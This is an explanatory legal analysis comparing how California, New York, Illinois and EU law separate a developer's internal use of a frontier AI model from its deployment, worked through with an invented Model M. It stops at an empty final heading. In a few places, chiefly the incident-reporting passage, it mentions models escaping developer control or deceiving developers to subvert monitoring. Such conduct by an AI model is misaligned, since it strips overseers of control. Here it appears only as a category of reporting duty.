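# Legal tests separating internal use from deployment of frontier AI models

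## What depends on whether a model has been deployed

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that train the largest and most capable AI models. California enacted the first American one in September 2025, New York and Illinois have since followed, and the European Union regulates the same kind of model under its AI Act. The state laws aim to prevent catastrophic harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. They mostly require developers to disclose information through risk frameworks, public reports on new models, and notices of accidents.

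Some of these duties begin when a developer *deploys* a model, which under the three state laws means, roughly, letting a third party have it for some purpose other than developing or evaluating it. EU law instead uses *placing on the market*, the first supply of a model in the Union. Other duties apply even if the developer has shown the model to nobody. Lawyers call a developer's own use of a model, without giving outsiders access, *internal use*. Which duties apply can depend on whether a given arrangement, such as a contractor's login or a trial for ten selected companies, still counts as internal use. No court appears to have ruled on any of these definitions yet.

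### From training to release

The developer first trains the model by feeding a very large body of text and other data through a network of numerical parameters, called weights, and adjusting them over weeks or months. It then trains the model further, using methods such as fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs that score well. Staff usually start using the model before training is finished. They try out early versions, and once a version is good enough, they use it for the company's own work, mainly writing code and running experiments, some of which help build the next model.

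Outside testing tends to overlap with internal use. The developer gives evaluators access to the model so they can look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. These evaluators are either private organisations or a government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute. In a limited preview, selected outside organisations can use a model that is not yet available to the public. General release then opens it to anyone who signs up or pays. A company can skip stages, run several together, or keep the model for itself.

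Months can pass between the first internal use of a model and its release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its system card, and announced the release on 14 March 2023 after, by its own account, six months of work on safety. Microsoft disclosed the same day that its Bing chatbot, which it had opened to testers in February, had been running on GPT-4 for five weeks. A duty that runs from first outside access would therefore have applied before OpenAI announced the model. Anthropic kept its first Claude model internal for longer. The company said in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the model in the spring of 2022 and preferred to use it for safety research. A Claude model became generally available in March 2023.

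More recently, the *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, put the internal frontier about two months ahead of the public one on average. This figure is not quite comparable to GPT-4's interval, which runs from the end of one model's training to its release, whereas METR's is the gap between what companies have and what the public has. An average of two months could also include many models released almost immediately and a few kept internal for half a year, and those few matter most for a law about internal use.

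### The four laws in December 2026

Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. Companies send their confidential filings to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General enforces the law. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues (2026) described the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy, with companies designing and disclosing their own risk practices and public bodies checking the claims. On that view, policymakers have little evidence about any stage of a model's life that generates no disclosure.

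New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the legislature passed a bill in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that an amendment would follow, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amending statute, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the original article and replaced it with one much closer to California's. The June 2025 text never took effect, so commentary on it describes a superseded version of the law.

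DIGIT, a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services, opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and large developers have until 1 January to register. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit that will lead enforcement of the Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

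Illinois has the most awkward start dates. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The National Law Review gives 1 January 2027 as its effective date and adds that many of the substantive obligations begin in 2028. Only two duties in the text carry a 2028 date, the published risk framework and the annual audit, though these are the heaviest. The transparency report, the internal-use summaries and incident reporting have no separate start date, so on a plain reading they begin when the Act takes effect. A large developer that deploys a model in 2027 must therefore summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, even though Illinois will not require that framework until 2028. In practice, the developer can probably use the framework that California already requires.

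One chapter of the EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, deals with *general-purpose AI models*, those able to perform a wide range of tasks. The duties in that chapter have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them, with fines, on 2 August 2026.

Congress could displace the three state laws with a federal statute, and Wiley Rein noted in April that the Trump administration was pressing for one.

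### Compute and revenue thresholds

All three state laws set the same compute threshold. A *frontier model* is a foundation model (one with broad training data and general abilities) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Later work on the model counts towards the total. If a company trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model. A model can cross the threshold this way while it is still in internal use.

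A *frontier developer* is a person who has trained a frontier model or has started to. The California and New York definitions also count computing power that the person "intends to use", but the Illinois definition omits those words. In California and New York, a company can therefore be a frontier developer from the first day of a big training run. It is less clear whether its half-finished model is already a frontier model, because that definition is in the past tense ("was trained"). This can matter in practice because incident reports concern frontier models, and staff may be using a model well before training ends.

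The heavier duties apply to a *large frontier developer*, whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a laboratory with modest sales can qualify because of its parent's revenue. The New York and Illinois provisions that set civil penalties for missing reports name only large frontier developers, and Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* describes California's the same way. A smaller frontier developer must still publish a transparency report and report incidents, but faces no comparable fine for failing to do so. Gluck notes that California's Department of Technology may recommend changes to the definitions as the technology develops.

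In Europe, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry *systemic risk*, the category with the strictest duties, once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Revenue does not affect whether those duties apply.

### Duties by trigger

The state laws distinguish use from deployment. Their shared definition of catastrophic risk lists the two separately, covering a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. The table sorts the main duties by the event that triggers each one.

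| Duty | Trigger in the state laws | California | New York (from 1 January 2027) | Illinois (from 1 January 2027 unless stated) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | § 22757.12(c) | § 1421(3) | § 10(c) | Nearest equivalent: technical documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary (Art. 53) |
| Published risk framework that covers internal use | Being a large frontier developer | § 22757.12(a) | § 1421(1) | § 10(a), from 1 January 2028 | No published framework in the Act itself; duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk (Art. 55) |
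| Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Being a large frontier developer with such an assessment | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies: § 22757.12(d) | Every three months, or on another schedule that the office agrees to: § 1422(2) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, apparently with the agency's agreement: § 10(e) | None |
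| Incident report | A critical safety incident, whether or not the model is deployed | 15 days: § 22757.13(c) | 72 hours: § 1422(3) | 72 hours: § 15(c) | Serious incidents, without undue delay (Art. 55) |
| Registration or notice | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | None | § 1428, renewed every two years | § 18, renewed every year | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute test, or of knowing that the model will (Art. 52) |
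| Independent audit | Being a large frontier developer | None | None | Every year from 2028: § 10(d) | None |

Only the top row of the table depends on deployment alone. The transparency report is also fairly brief for a smaller developer, which need only publish a website address, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. In Illinois, it must provide those summaries in a machine-readable format. A system card, the long technical document that laboratories commonly publish with a new model, can satisfy all of these requirements. The report is due before or at the moment of deployment. A new one is due with each substantially modified version,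 and the developer defines in its own framework when a modification is substantial.

The state laws come closest to regulating internal use directly in their requirements for the developer's framework. All three require the developer to describe how it reviews its risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", a phrase none of them defines. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use itself, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty, so its published promises about internal use have some legal force. However, the company largely decides how much to promise. Gluck points out that neither the California nor the New York law prescribes any particular test.

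The requirement for periodic summaries is loose in the same way. A large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but this duty does not itself require an assessment. That requirement has to come from the developer's framework, so a developer whose framework requires little assessment could comply with a summary that contains little.

California, New York and Illinois all require these summaries, but the terms differ. A California developer may replace the three-month interval with another reasonable schedule by telling the Office of Emergency Services in writing. In New York, the state's office must agree to the new schedule. The Illinois law is worded so clumsily that the agency's agreement could apply to either the schedule or the written updates about it. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the New York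 department's current guidance calls for filing within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, so the summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by 30 April.

These summaries are confidential, and in California this is the result of an amendment to SB 53. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill was amended to remove internal-use risk assessments from the public disclosure requirements and to require confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services instead. The published transparency report and the confidential summary are separate duties in separate subdivisions, although Gluck's comparison describes the transparency report as requiring publication of a summary of internal-use assessments. The amendment made the distinction between use and deployment more important, because it now also largely determines whether information about a particular model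 goes to the public or only to the state government.

Incident reporting duties apply whether or not a model has been deployed. The operative sections in California and New York cover any incident involving a developer's frontier models, and the reporting form must record whether the incident was associated with internal use, although the legislative findings refer to the "post-deployment impacts" of AI. Most kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, either death or injury after someone steals the weights or the developer loses control of the model, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The exception is when a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, which must be reported if it happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. This is probably the most likely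 ground for reporting an incident with a model that has never left the laboratory. Both states also require disclosure to a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Two further duties apply from the start in California, and Illinois imposes them too. A frontier developer may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk from its models or punish employees in safety roles who report a serious danger. New York has the rule on false statements but, as Gluck notes, no protection for whistleblowers.

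The duties in the EU column may not apply to every model before release. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from its development as well as from its supply and use, and recital 114 of the Act refers to measures along the model's entire lifecycle, which suggests that the duties apply before release. But they bind a "provider", which the Act defines partly as someone who places a model on the market. The duties plausibly cover the earlier stages of a model that is on its way to market, but whether they cover a model that its developer never means to supply depends on the EU definitions.

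### Model M

Model M is an invented model, used from here on to compare the tests. Its developer trained it with 2 × 10^26 operations, which is twice the American compute threshold and twenty times the European one. The developer had revenue of $3 billion in the preceding calendar year, six times the threshold for a large frontier developer. The developer's staff work in San Francisco and Dublin.

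Suppose a developer's staff begin using Model M in early January 2027 and nobody else has access. Almost all of California's requirements already apply, but the developer does not have to publish a report on Model M. It must have a framework on its website that covers internal use, and must follow it. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services its periodic summaries and, if a serious incident occurs, a report on it within 15 days.

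New York is different, because the RAISE Act covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. On the facts given, nobody is developing or running Model M there. That would change if the servers were in Buffalo or one of the engineers worked from a flat in Brooklyn. Illinois limits its registration duty in a similar way, but not the rest of its Act. Read literally, its quarterly summary requirement applies to a large frontier developer anywhere, though state courts usually presume that a statute does not cover conduct wholly outside the state. Whether use by the Dublin staff brings Model M under EU law is a harder question, which depends on the European test.

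On 1 March the developer opens Model M to paying customers across the United States and Europe. In California the only new duty is to publish the transparency report, with its risk summaries, by the time the first customer gets access. In New York the whole Act now applies to Model M, including the 72-hour incident deadline and the internal-use summaries, and the developer must have a disclosure statement on file before it deploys there. Illinois also requires a transparency report and a disclosure statement. In the EU the developer has placed a model on the market, so it must provide the documentation listed in the table and meet the systemic-risk duties.

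Maximum penalties vary widely by jurisdiction. California's is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. A company with $3 billion in annual revenue brings in that amount about every three hours. New York and Illinois can seek up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the same company could be fined up to $90 million.

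Model M was in internal use for about two months, close to METR's average. With so short a period, the public report may well appear before the first confidential summary covering the model is due, depending on when the developer's reporting period ends. If the developer had kept Model M in internal use for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, the Office of Emergency Services could have expected about two summaries before the developer had to publish anything about the model.

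## The American state test: access by a third party

The state laws define deployment more narrowly than software engineers do. Engineers commonly say they have "deployed" a program once it is running, whoever is using it, so in their sense a laboratory whose staff work with a new model every day has deployed it internally. Section 22757.11(e) of California's Business and Professions Code, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in full in *California SB 53* (2025), defines deploying as to "make a frontier model available to a third party" so that the recipient can use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

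A company can therefore run a frontier model at full scale for a year without deploying it. Other provisions fit this reading. The phrase "or use it extensively internally" in the framework provisions would be odd if internal use were a kind of deployment. The registration rules in New York and Illinois apply to companies that "develop, deploy, or operate" a model, so operating a model differs from deploying it. California lawmakers had also addressed use explicitly in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have prohibited "releasing or using" models that posed an unreasonable risk, according to the July version of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

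### Making the model available

SB 53 does not define "make available". In ordinary English, a thing is available once somebody can use it, so a service that opens to customers at midnight is available then, even if nobody logs in until morning. This reading suits the deadline for the transparency report, because a developer controls when access opens but not when customers first use it. On this reading, an announcement or a signed contract does not make a model available until the customer has a working login.

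A developer makes a model available whether it sends out a copy of the weights, opens a website, or offers an API, an interface through which other companies' programs can call the model. The Illinois General Assembly requires a large developer to keep its audit report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years", which implies that deployment continues until the developer withdraws the model.

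Outsiders must receive access to the model itself. If a laboratory's staff use a model to write a program and then sell the program, the buyers have the model's output but no access to the model. On the text, that is not deployment, however large the effects of the output. The distinction is less clear if customers send in questions and an employee pastes them into the model and returns the answers. A court could reasonably decide that those customers are using the model and that the employee is only part of the interface.

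Theft of a model is not deployment, because the developer has not made the model available to the thief. The incident provision on stolen weights requires death or injury, so a theft that has caused neither is not a reportable incident under that provision.

### Who is a third party

The definition depends on the term "third party", but California's codified definitions have no entry for "third party", "person" or "primary purpose", according to a May 2026 copy on the legal research site CounselStack. The natural meaning of "third party" is anyone other than the developer.

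Other provisions of the act partly clarify who counts as a third party. A framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and a large developer's transparency report must cover the involvement of "third-party evaluators". Outside evaluators are therefore third parties, which explains why the definition needs an exception for them. The provision on securing unreleased weights refers to "internal or external parties", so the drafters evidently regarded some people with access as inside the company, but they gave no rule for identifying them. The definition also does not mention affiliates, although the act expressly counts their revenue in determining which developers are large.

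### The four purposes

Any one of the four purposes is enough, since the definition joins them with "or". "Use" is the broadest and includes typing a single question. "Modification" would cover fine-tuning the model on a company's own documents, "copying" would cover downloading the weights, and "combination with other software" would cover building the model into a company's own product. Nearly everyone who wants access to a model wants to use it, so the other three purposes will rarely decide a case. They could matter if a company took the weights to pass them on and never ran the model itself.

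The four purposes do not include storing the model or watching it run. The act lists storage beside use and deployment in its definition of catastrophic risk. A firm that only holds an encrypted copy for the developer could argue that it does not have the model for any of the four purposes, though it would have to explain why storing a copy is not "copying". If staff demonstrate Model M on a stage while journalists watch, no outsider has use of the model, but on a literal reading a journalist does once staff hand over the keyboard.

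### What does not matter

The text makes several familiar features of a product launch irrelevant:

- **Price.** Free access counts in the same way as paid access.
- **Number of recipients.** The definition refers to "a third party", so one is enough.
- **Publicity.** Access under a confidentiality agreement is still access.
- **Labels.** Calling the arrangement a beta, a pilot or a preview changes nothing unless the exception applies.

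A developer that secretly lets a single bank use Model M must publish a transparency report about the model on its website by the time the bank gets access. It may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If it does, it must describe the character of the redactions and the reasons for them, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Redaction could hide a good deal of detail, but probably not the fact that the model exists.

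Lawyers and officials often summarise the test in looser terms. Mayer Brown (2025) kept close to the text, describing the report as due when a developer makes a model available to a third party. But the law firm ZwillGen wrote that the duty arises when developers "release" a model, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection referred in September 2025 to "a transparency report for each released model". The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), so some members may well have had the committee's description in mind.

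A developer could make only a weak argument that the Legislature did not have private access for one bank in mind. The argument would rest on the word "release," which usually suggests an opening to the public. SB 53 requires the report to give the model's "release date" and refers elsewhere to "unreleased" weights. But the Legislature attached the duty to "deploy," which it defined, and left "release" undefined. Most deployments are public releases, which is probably why "release" seemed good enough for a summary and for an entry on a form.

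### The exception for developing or evaluating "the frontier model"

Without an exception, a developer that gave outsiders early access to test a model, or to help finish it, would have to publish a report on the model before it was finished. The July analysis called such access for outside assessors "predeployment access", which is good evidence that lawmakers saw it as coming before deployment.

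The last three words of the exception are hard to apply when a third party uses one model to develop another. Suppose the developer of Model M hires an outside engineering firm and gives it Model M to write training code for a successor, Model N. The firm is doing development work for the developer, but it is developing Model N, so it is unclear whether the developer has deployed Model M.

Read literally, the definition counts giving a third party access to Model M as deployment unless the purpose is to develop or evaluate Model M itself. The definition begins with "a frontier model" and then refers to "the frontier model", which in normal English means the one just mentioned. The drafters used other words to refer to more than one model. The framework provisions refer to the developer's "frontier models" in the plural, and the compute threshold refers to "a preceding foundation model". In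 July the bill's definition said "foundation model" throughout. When the drafters later narrowed it, they changed the noun in both sentences, so the two still matched.

The best argument for the literal reading, though, is that the alternative would exempt too much. If access to M for developing some other model were exempt, the exemption would also cover a rival laboratory that bought access to M to help build its own model, and every start-up that subscribed mainly for help with training a frontier model. These are ordinary customers, and nothing in the act suggests that lawmakers wanted to leave them out. A supporter of the purposive reading can avoid this result by limiting the exception to the developer's own models, but a court would have to add that limit to the text.

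On the purposive reading, the developer has not deployed M, because the exception is meant to separate a laboratory's development work from the supply of its product. The best argument for this reading is that the act's definition of a frontier model counts later training towards the compute total, and so treats development as a continuing process. Suppose a contractor uses version 3 of Model M to grade answers, and the developer uses the grades to train version 4. If version 4 is a further-trained version 3, the contractor is arguably developing "the frontier model" even on the literal reading. If the developer instead trains version 4 from scratch, the same contractor, doing the same work with the same access, falls outside the exception on the literal reading. Lawmakers seem unlikely to have wanted a public report to depend on how the laboratory starts its next training run, which the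 contractor may know nothing about.

The confidential summaries may not cover work by an outside firm, which weakens any purposive argument that they are the proper place for information about models that only help to build other models. The summaries concern risk from "internal use", another term the act does not define, and an outside firm's work may not count as internal. Under the purposive reading, the engineering firm's access to Model M might therefore appear in neither the public report nor the confidential summary, which would be a strange outcome for a law about disclosure.

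The literal reading is stronger. Courts generally start with the words and look to purpose when the words are unclear, and "the frontier model" is fairly clear. The literal reading is also safer for a developer to assume, because a developer who is wrong about it will have published one system card early. The purposive reading is most likely to succeed where Model N is a close descendant of Model M and the contractor works under the laboratory's direction.

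### Proving the primary purpose

The word "primary" means that the exception can apply even when access has some other purposes. An evaluator who also uses Model M to edit its test report is still mainly evaluating. A paying customer who sometimes rates an answer remains mainly a customer, even if the developer uses the ratings in training.

The cases in between are harder, partly because the definition does not say whose purpose counts. Suppose a software company gets Model M free for six weeks. Five of its engineers run tests that the developer designed, and 200 others use the model for their normal work. The developer may have mainly wanted the tests, while the company mainly wanted the coding help. Grammatically, the purpose belongs to the act of making the model available, which the developer does, so the wording favours looking at the developer's purpose. A court would still be unlikely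 to accept the developer's account of its purpose if most of the access it gave had nothing to do with testing.

It is also unclear how large a purpose must be to count as primary. "Primary" could mean the largest single purpose or more than half of the total. If 40% of the reason for an arrangement is evaluation, 35% is the recipient's own work and 25% is a future sales contract, evaluation is primary only in the first sense. A court could not measure motives this precisely and would have to infer them from the facts of the arrangement.

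The contract is the starting point. Terms that limit the recipient to a test plan, require a written report and forbid use in its own products point to evaluation. Payment also matters here, although it is irrelevant to the first half of the definition, because a developer normally pays people to develop or evaluate its model, whereas customers pay the developer. How the developer chose recipients may also be evidence, since a developer looking for weaknesses would pick people who are good at finding them, and one looking for sales would pick large potential buyers. Usage logs show what the recipients did. Internal emails show what the developer expected them to do, and whether anyone read the results or changed the model in response.

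The developer holds most of this evidence, so it matters who has to prove whether the exception applies, and the act does not settle that. A party that relies on an exception often has to show that it applies. But the developer could reply that this exception is part of the definition of "deploy", and that an Attorney General who alleges an unreported deployment must prove every part of that definition.

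The report is due by the time access begins, so the developer has to classify the access in advance, based on the use it intends, but the actual use can change later. If the 200 engineers only begin their normal work with Model M in the fourth week, and the developer sees this in its logs and leaves their accounts open, it is probably now making the model available for a different primary purpose. On that view, both the deployment and the duty to have a report on the website begin in week four.

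An honest mistake would not excuse a missing report, because SB 53's good-faith defence covers statements about risk and compliance but not a failure to publish. The simplest precaution is to separate testing from other uses. The developer can give the five testers accounts under a testing agreement and make the other 200 engineers wait until the report is published.

### The same words in New York and Illinois

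The three state laws' definitions of "deploy" differ by only one word. On this point, the laws fit the description in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which called them "substantially harmonized". Another law firm's analysis, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), described an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
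|---|---|---|---|
| Main definition | "make a frontier model available to a third party" for the four purposes | Identical | Identical |
| Primary purposes excepted | "developing or evaluating" | "developing or evaluating" | "researching, developing, or evaluating" |
| Object of the exception | "the frontier model" | "the frontier model" | "the frontier model" |
| "Third party" | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined |
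| "Person" | Not defined in the act's list | Defined; ends with "nongovernmental" bodies | Defined; ends with "nongovernmental" bodies |

The New York wording comes from Assembly bill A 9449 (New York State Assembly, 2026). Governor Hochul signed the companion Senate bill, S 8828 (MLex, *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law*, 2026), so the signed text is the one to quote when citing the definition in a filing.

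Illinois's extra word helps people who study a model without building or testing it. For example, a university group might want early access to Model M to study how it stores facts. If the group does not measure the model's abilities or risks, its work is arguably not "evaluating", so the access might count as deployment in California and New York but clearly would not in Illinois. The word was already in the second Senate amendment to the Illinois bill, so it was not a last-minute slip.

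However, the object of "researching" is still "the frontier model". A chemist who uses Model M to look for a better catalyst is researching catalysts rather than the model, and a firm that uses Model M for research on Model N faces the same difficulty in Illinois as elsewhere. The extra word may not save a developer much work in practice. If the same access counts as deployment in California, the developer has to publish a report on its website anyway, where readers in Illinois can see it.

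New York's act does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in the state, to the extent that they carry out academic research on AI models. This exempts a university that trains a frontier model for research. It does not obviously help a company that gives a university access to its model, because the act still applies to the company.

### Whether a government can be a third party

New York's definition of "person" lists individuals, partnerships, companies and similar bodies, and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". Illinois's list is nearly the same, but has "business" and "trust" as separate items where New York has "business trust". Both lists appear to leave out government bodies, so it is unclear whether a developer that gives Model M to a government department for everyday office work has deployed it under either state's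 law.

A developer could argue that "third party" does not include governments. In legal drafting a "party" is usually a person, and the only definition of a person in these laws appears to exclude governments. On this reading, a developer could supply its models to every ministry and agency without publishing a report.

The better view is that a government department is a third party. Both laws use "person" to define who counts as a frontier developer and who counts as an affiliate. Excluding government from that term therefore has a sensible purpose, which is to keep public bodies that train models from being regulated as developers. The definition of "deploy" does not use the word. Where the drafters wanted to treat government differently, they said so expressly, as when they excluded the federal government's lawful activity from the definition of catastrophic risk. The question does not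 arise for a government body that only evaluates a model, because the exception covers its access either way.

California's list does not define "person", so there the developer would lack even the textual starting point for this argument.

### Who can change the definition

California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It can also comment on "deploy", "third party" and "internal use", but it has no duty to do so. Its recommendations go only to the Legislature, which would have to amend the act to adopt them.

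The department's review does not cover "deploy", which is a pity because one of the review's criteria would suit the exception well. The department must consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a person or model is covered, and a test that depends on a developer's primary purpose does badly by that standard. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in September 2025 that the department's review had replaced this power, which was stronger but did not extend to "deploy" either.

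The other two states allow for broader recommendations. From 2028, New York's new office must include any recommended updates to the act in its annual report, and Illinois's emergency management agency must do the same from 2029. Either could propose a definition of "third party" or a clearer exception, but the state's legislature would again have to enact it. In California, any clarification will have to come from the Legislature or a court.

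### The test in five questions

The definition can be applied as five questions, in order. A "no" to any of them means the developer has not deployed the model. The answers below are for 1 March, when the developer opens Model M to paying customers.

1. **Is it a frontier model?** Yes. Model M is a foundation model above the compute threshold.
2. **Has the developer made the model itself available, and not just its output?** Yes. Customers can send their own requests to Model M from the moment the service opens.
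3. **Is at least one recipient a third party?** Yes. The customers are outside companies and members of the public with no other connection to the developer.
4. **Is the access for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software?** Yes. Customers use the model, and some build it into their own products.
5. **Is the primary purpose something other than developing or evaluating this same model?** Yes. The developer is selling a service and the customers want it for their own work. In Illinois the question also includes researching the model, which gives the same answer.

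The developer therefore deployed Model M in all three states on 1 March. This assumes that some of its customers are in New York and Illinois.

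## The European test: supply on the Union market

When the developer of Model M opens it to European customers on 1 March, it plainly places the model on the Union market. The developer's use of the model in January and February, when only its own staff had access, is much harder to classify. The EU's AI Act has no counterpart to the American definition of "deploy", and none of its articles explicitly specifies whether a developer's own use of a general-purpose model counts as placing it on the market. The answer has to come from a chain of definitions, one long recital and the European Commission's guidance, which do not fit together well.

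### The chain of definitions

The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to the *provider*, which Article 3(3) defines as a person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. On this wording, a company that trains a model but never places it on the market is not its provider.

Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as "the first making available" of a system or model "on the Union market". Under Article 3(10), making available means supplying the system or model, paid or free, for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity". The Act does not define "supply".

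Under these definitions, a developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model commercially on the Union market. This happens only once for each model, although the developer may keep making the model available to new customers for years. The developer can supply the model through any channel, and recital 97 mentions libraries, APIs, downloads and physical copies. The same test applies wherever the developer is located, but a developer outside the Union must appoint a representative there before it places a model on the market.

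Under Article 3(11), a provider puts an AI system *into service* when it supplies the system for its intended purpose, either directly to a deployer for first use or "for own use in the Union". EU law defines a *deployer* as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, other than for personal purposes. This can mislead readers of the American statutes, because a company whose staff use an AI system is a deployer under EU law even if it has deployed nothing under California law.

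### Own use of systems and own use of models

The words "own use" appear in Article 3(11) but not in Articles 3(9) or 3(10), and Article 3(11) covers only AI systems. A model is the trained network itself. A system combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat window, access to files and the ability to run code. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act covers providers who place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it covers only providers who place them on the market.

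The Act's wording suggests that own use brings a system under the Act, but not a model. An Irish bank that builds a program to assess loan applications and uses it in its own branches has put a system into service without selling anything. Article 2 has no equivalent of "putting into service" for models.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, concluded that internal operational use "may or may not be covered" by the Act. They contrasted the phrase "own use" in Article 3(11) with Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development of systems and models before they are placed on the market or put into service. Their argument is stronger for systems than for models, because Article 3(11) does not apply to models.

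The difference between systems and models matters because the Act's heavier duties for systems mostly concern high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit. A coding assistant for a laboratory's engineers is unlikely to be high-risk, so treating it as a system in service would require little of the laboratory. The duties to assess systemic risk, protect the weights and report serious incidents all fall under the rules for models.

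### Research, development and prototyping

Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Recital 97 describes a narrower exclusion, for models whose "sole purpose" before market placement is one of those activities. If engineers experiment with a model that the accounts department also uses, the experiments might be enough to exclude it under the article's wording, but not under the recital's. The recital's version makes more sense, since a laboratory could otherwise keep the exclusion by running an occasional experiment.

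Losing the exclusion does not create duties by itself. If the accounts department uses Model M, M is probably a general-purpose model under the Act, but the developer becomes its provider only by placing it on the market.

The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the two-week period for notifying can start before the main training run begins, because developers plan their computing power in advance. The Commission also considers a model's lifecycle to start with that run and treats later versions by the same developer as the same model. If Article 3(63) excluded every unfinished model, developers would have nothing to notify at that stage.

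One way to reconcile the provisions is to read the duties as covering the development of models intended for the Union market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* supports this reading, since it describes a duty to notify systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market". A developer that never intends to supply its model in the EU would then have no such duties, unless its internal use counts as supply.

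Some developers have promised more than this. Providers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to assessing systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle, and the Code's glossary counts a signatory's own use of a model as "use". But the Code cannot change who counts as a model's provider under the Act.

### The two conditions in recital 97

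Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. Recital 97 contains the passage that deals most directly with a developer's own use of its own model. Under this internal-process clause, the duties for models should "in any case" not apply to a model that its developer uses for "purely internal processes", on two conditions:

1. The process is "not essential for providing a product or a service to third parties".
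2. "The rights of natural persons are not affected."

Both conditions must hold, and the Act does not explain either. "Essential" could mean that the service would stop without the process, or only that the process contributes a lot to it. Suppose a company uses Model M to sort customer complaints before an employee answers them. Without M, employees could still answer the complaints, but more slowly, so the sorting is essential only in the second sense.

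The condition about rights could be very broad. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, and the recital sets no minimum for how seriously a process must affect someone. On a strict view, an assistant that can read employees' email already affects their rights, so the clause would cover little. A court might instead look for some consequence for a person, such as a rejected job application or a lower ranking among candidates.

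The condition about essential processes can also produce a different result from the American test. In California, selling software that staff wrote with a model does not count as deploying the model. Under recital 97, however, if the software depends on the model, the model could lose the exemption for internal processes.

For frontier models, the next sentence of the recital may matter more than either condition. It provides that general-purpose models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", according to the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Because this sentence comes straight after the clause, it looks like an exception. If so, internal use would exempt a smaller model but not one above the systemic-risk threshold, such as Model M.

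A developer could reply that the systemic-risk duties bind providers, so none of them is "relevant" to a company that has placed nothing on the market. This reading fits the articles better, but it makes "always" almost redundant. Reading the sentence as an exception explains why the drafters put it where they did.

### Internal use in the Commission's guidelines

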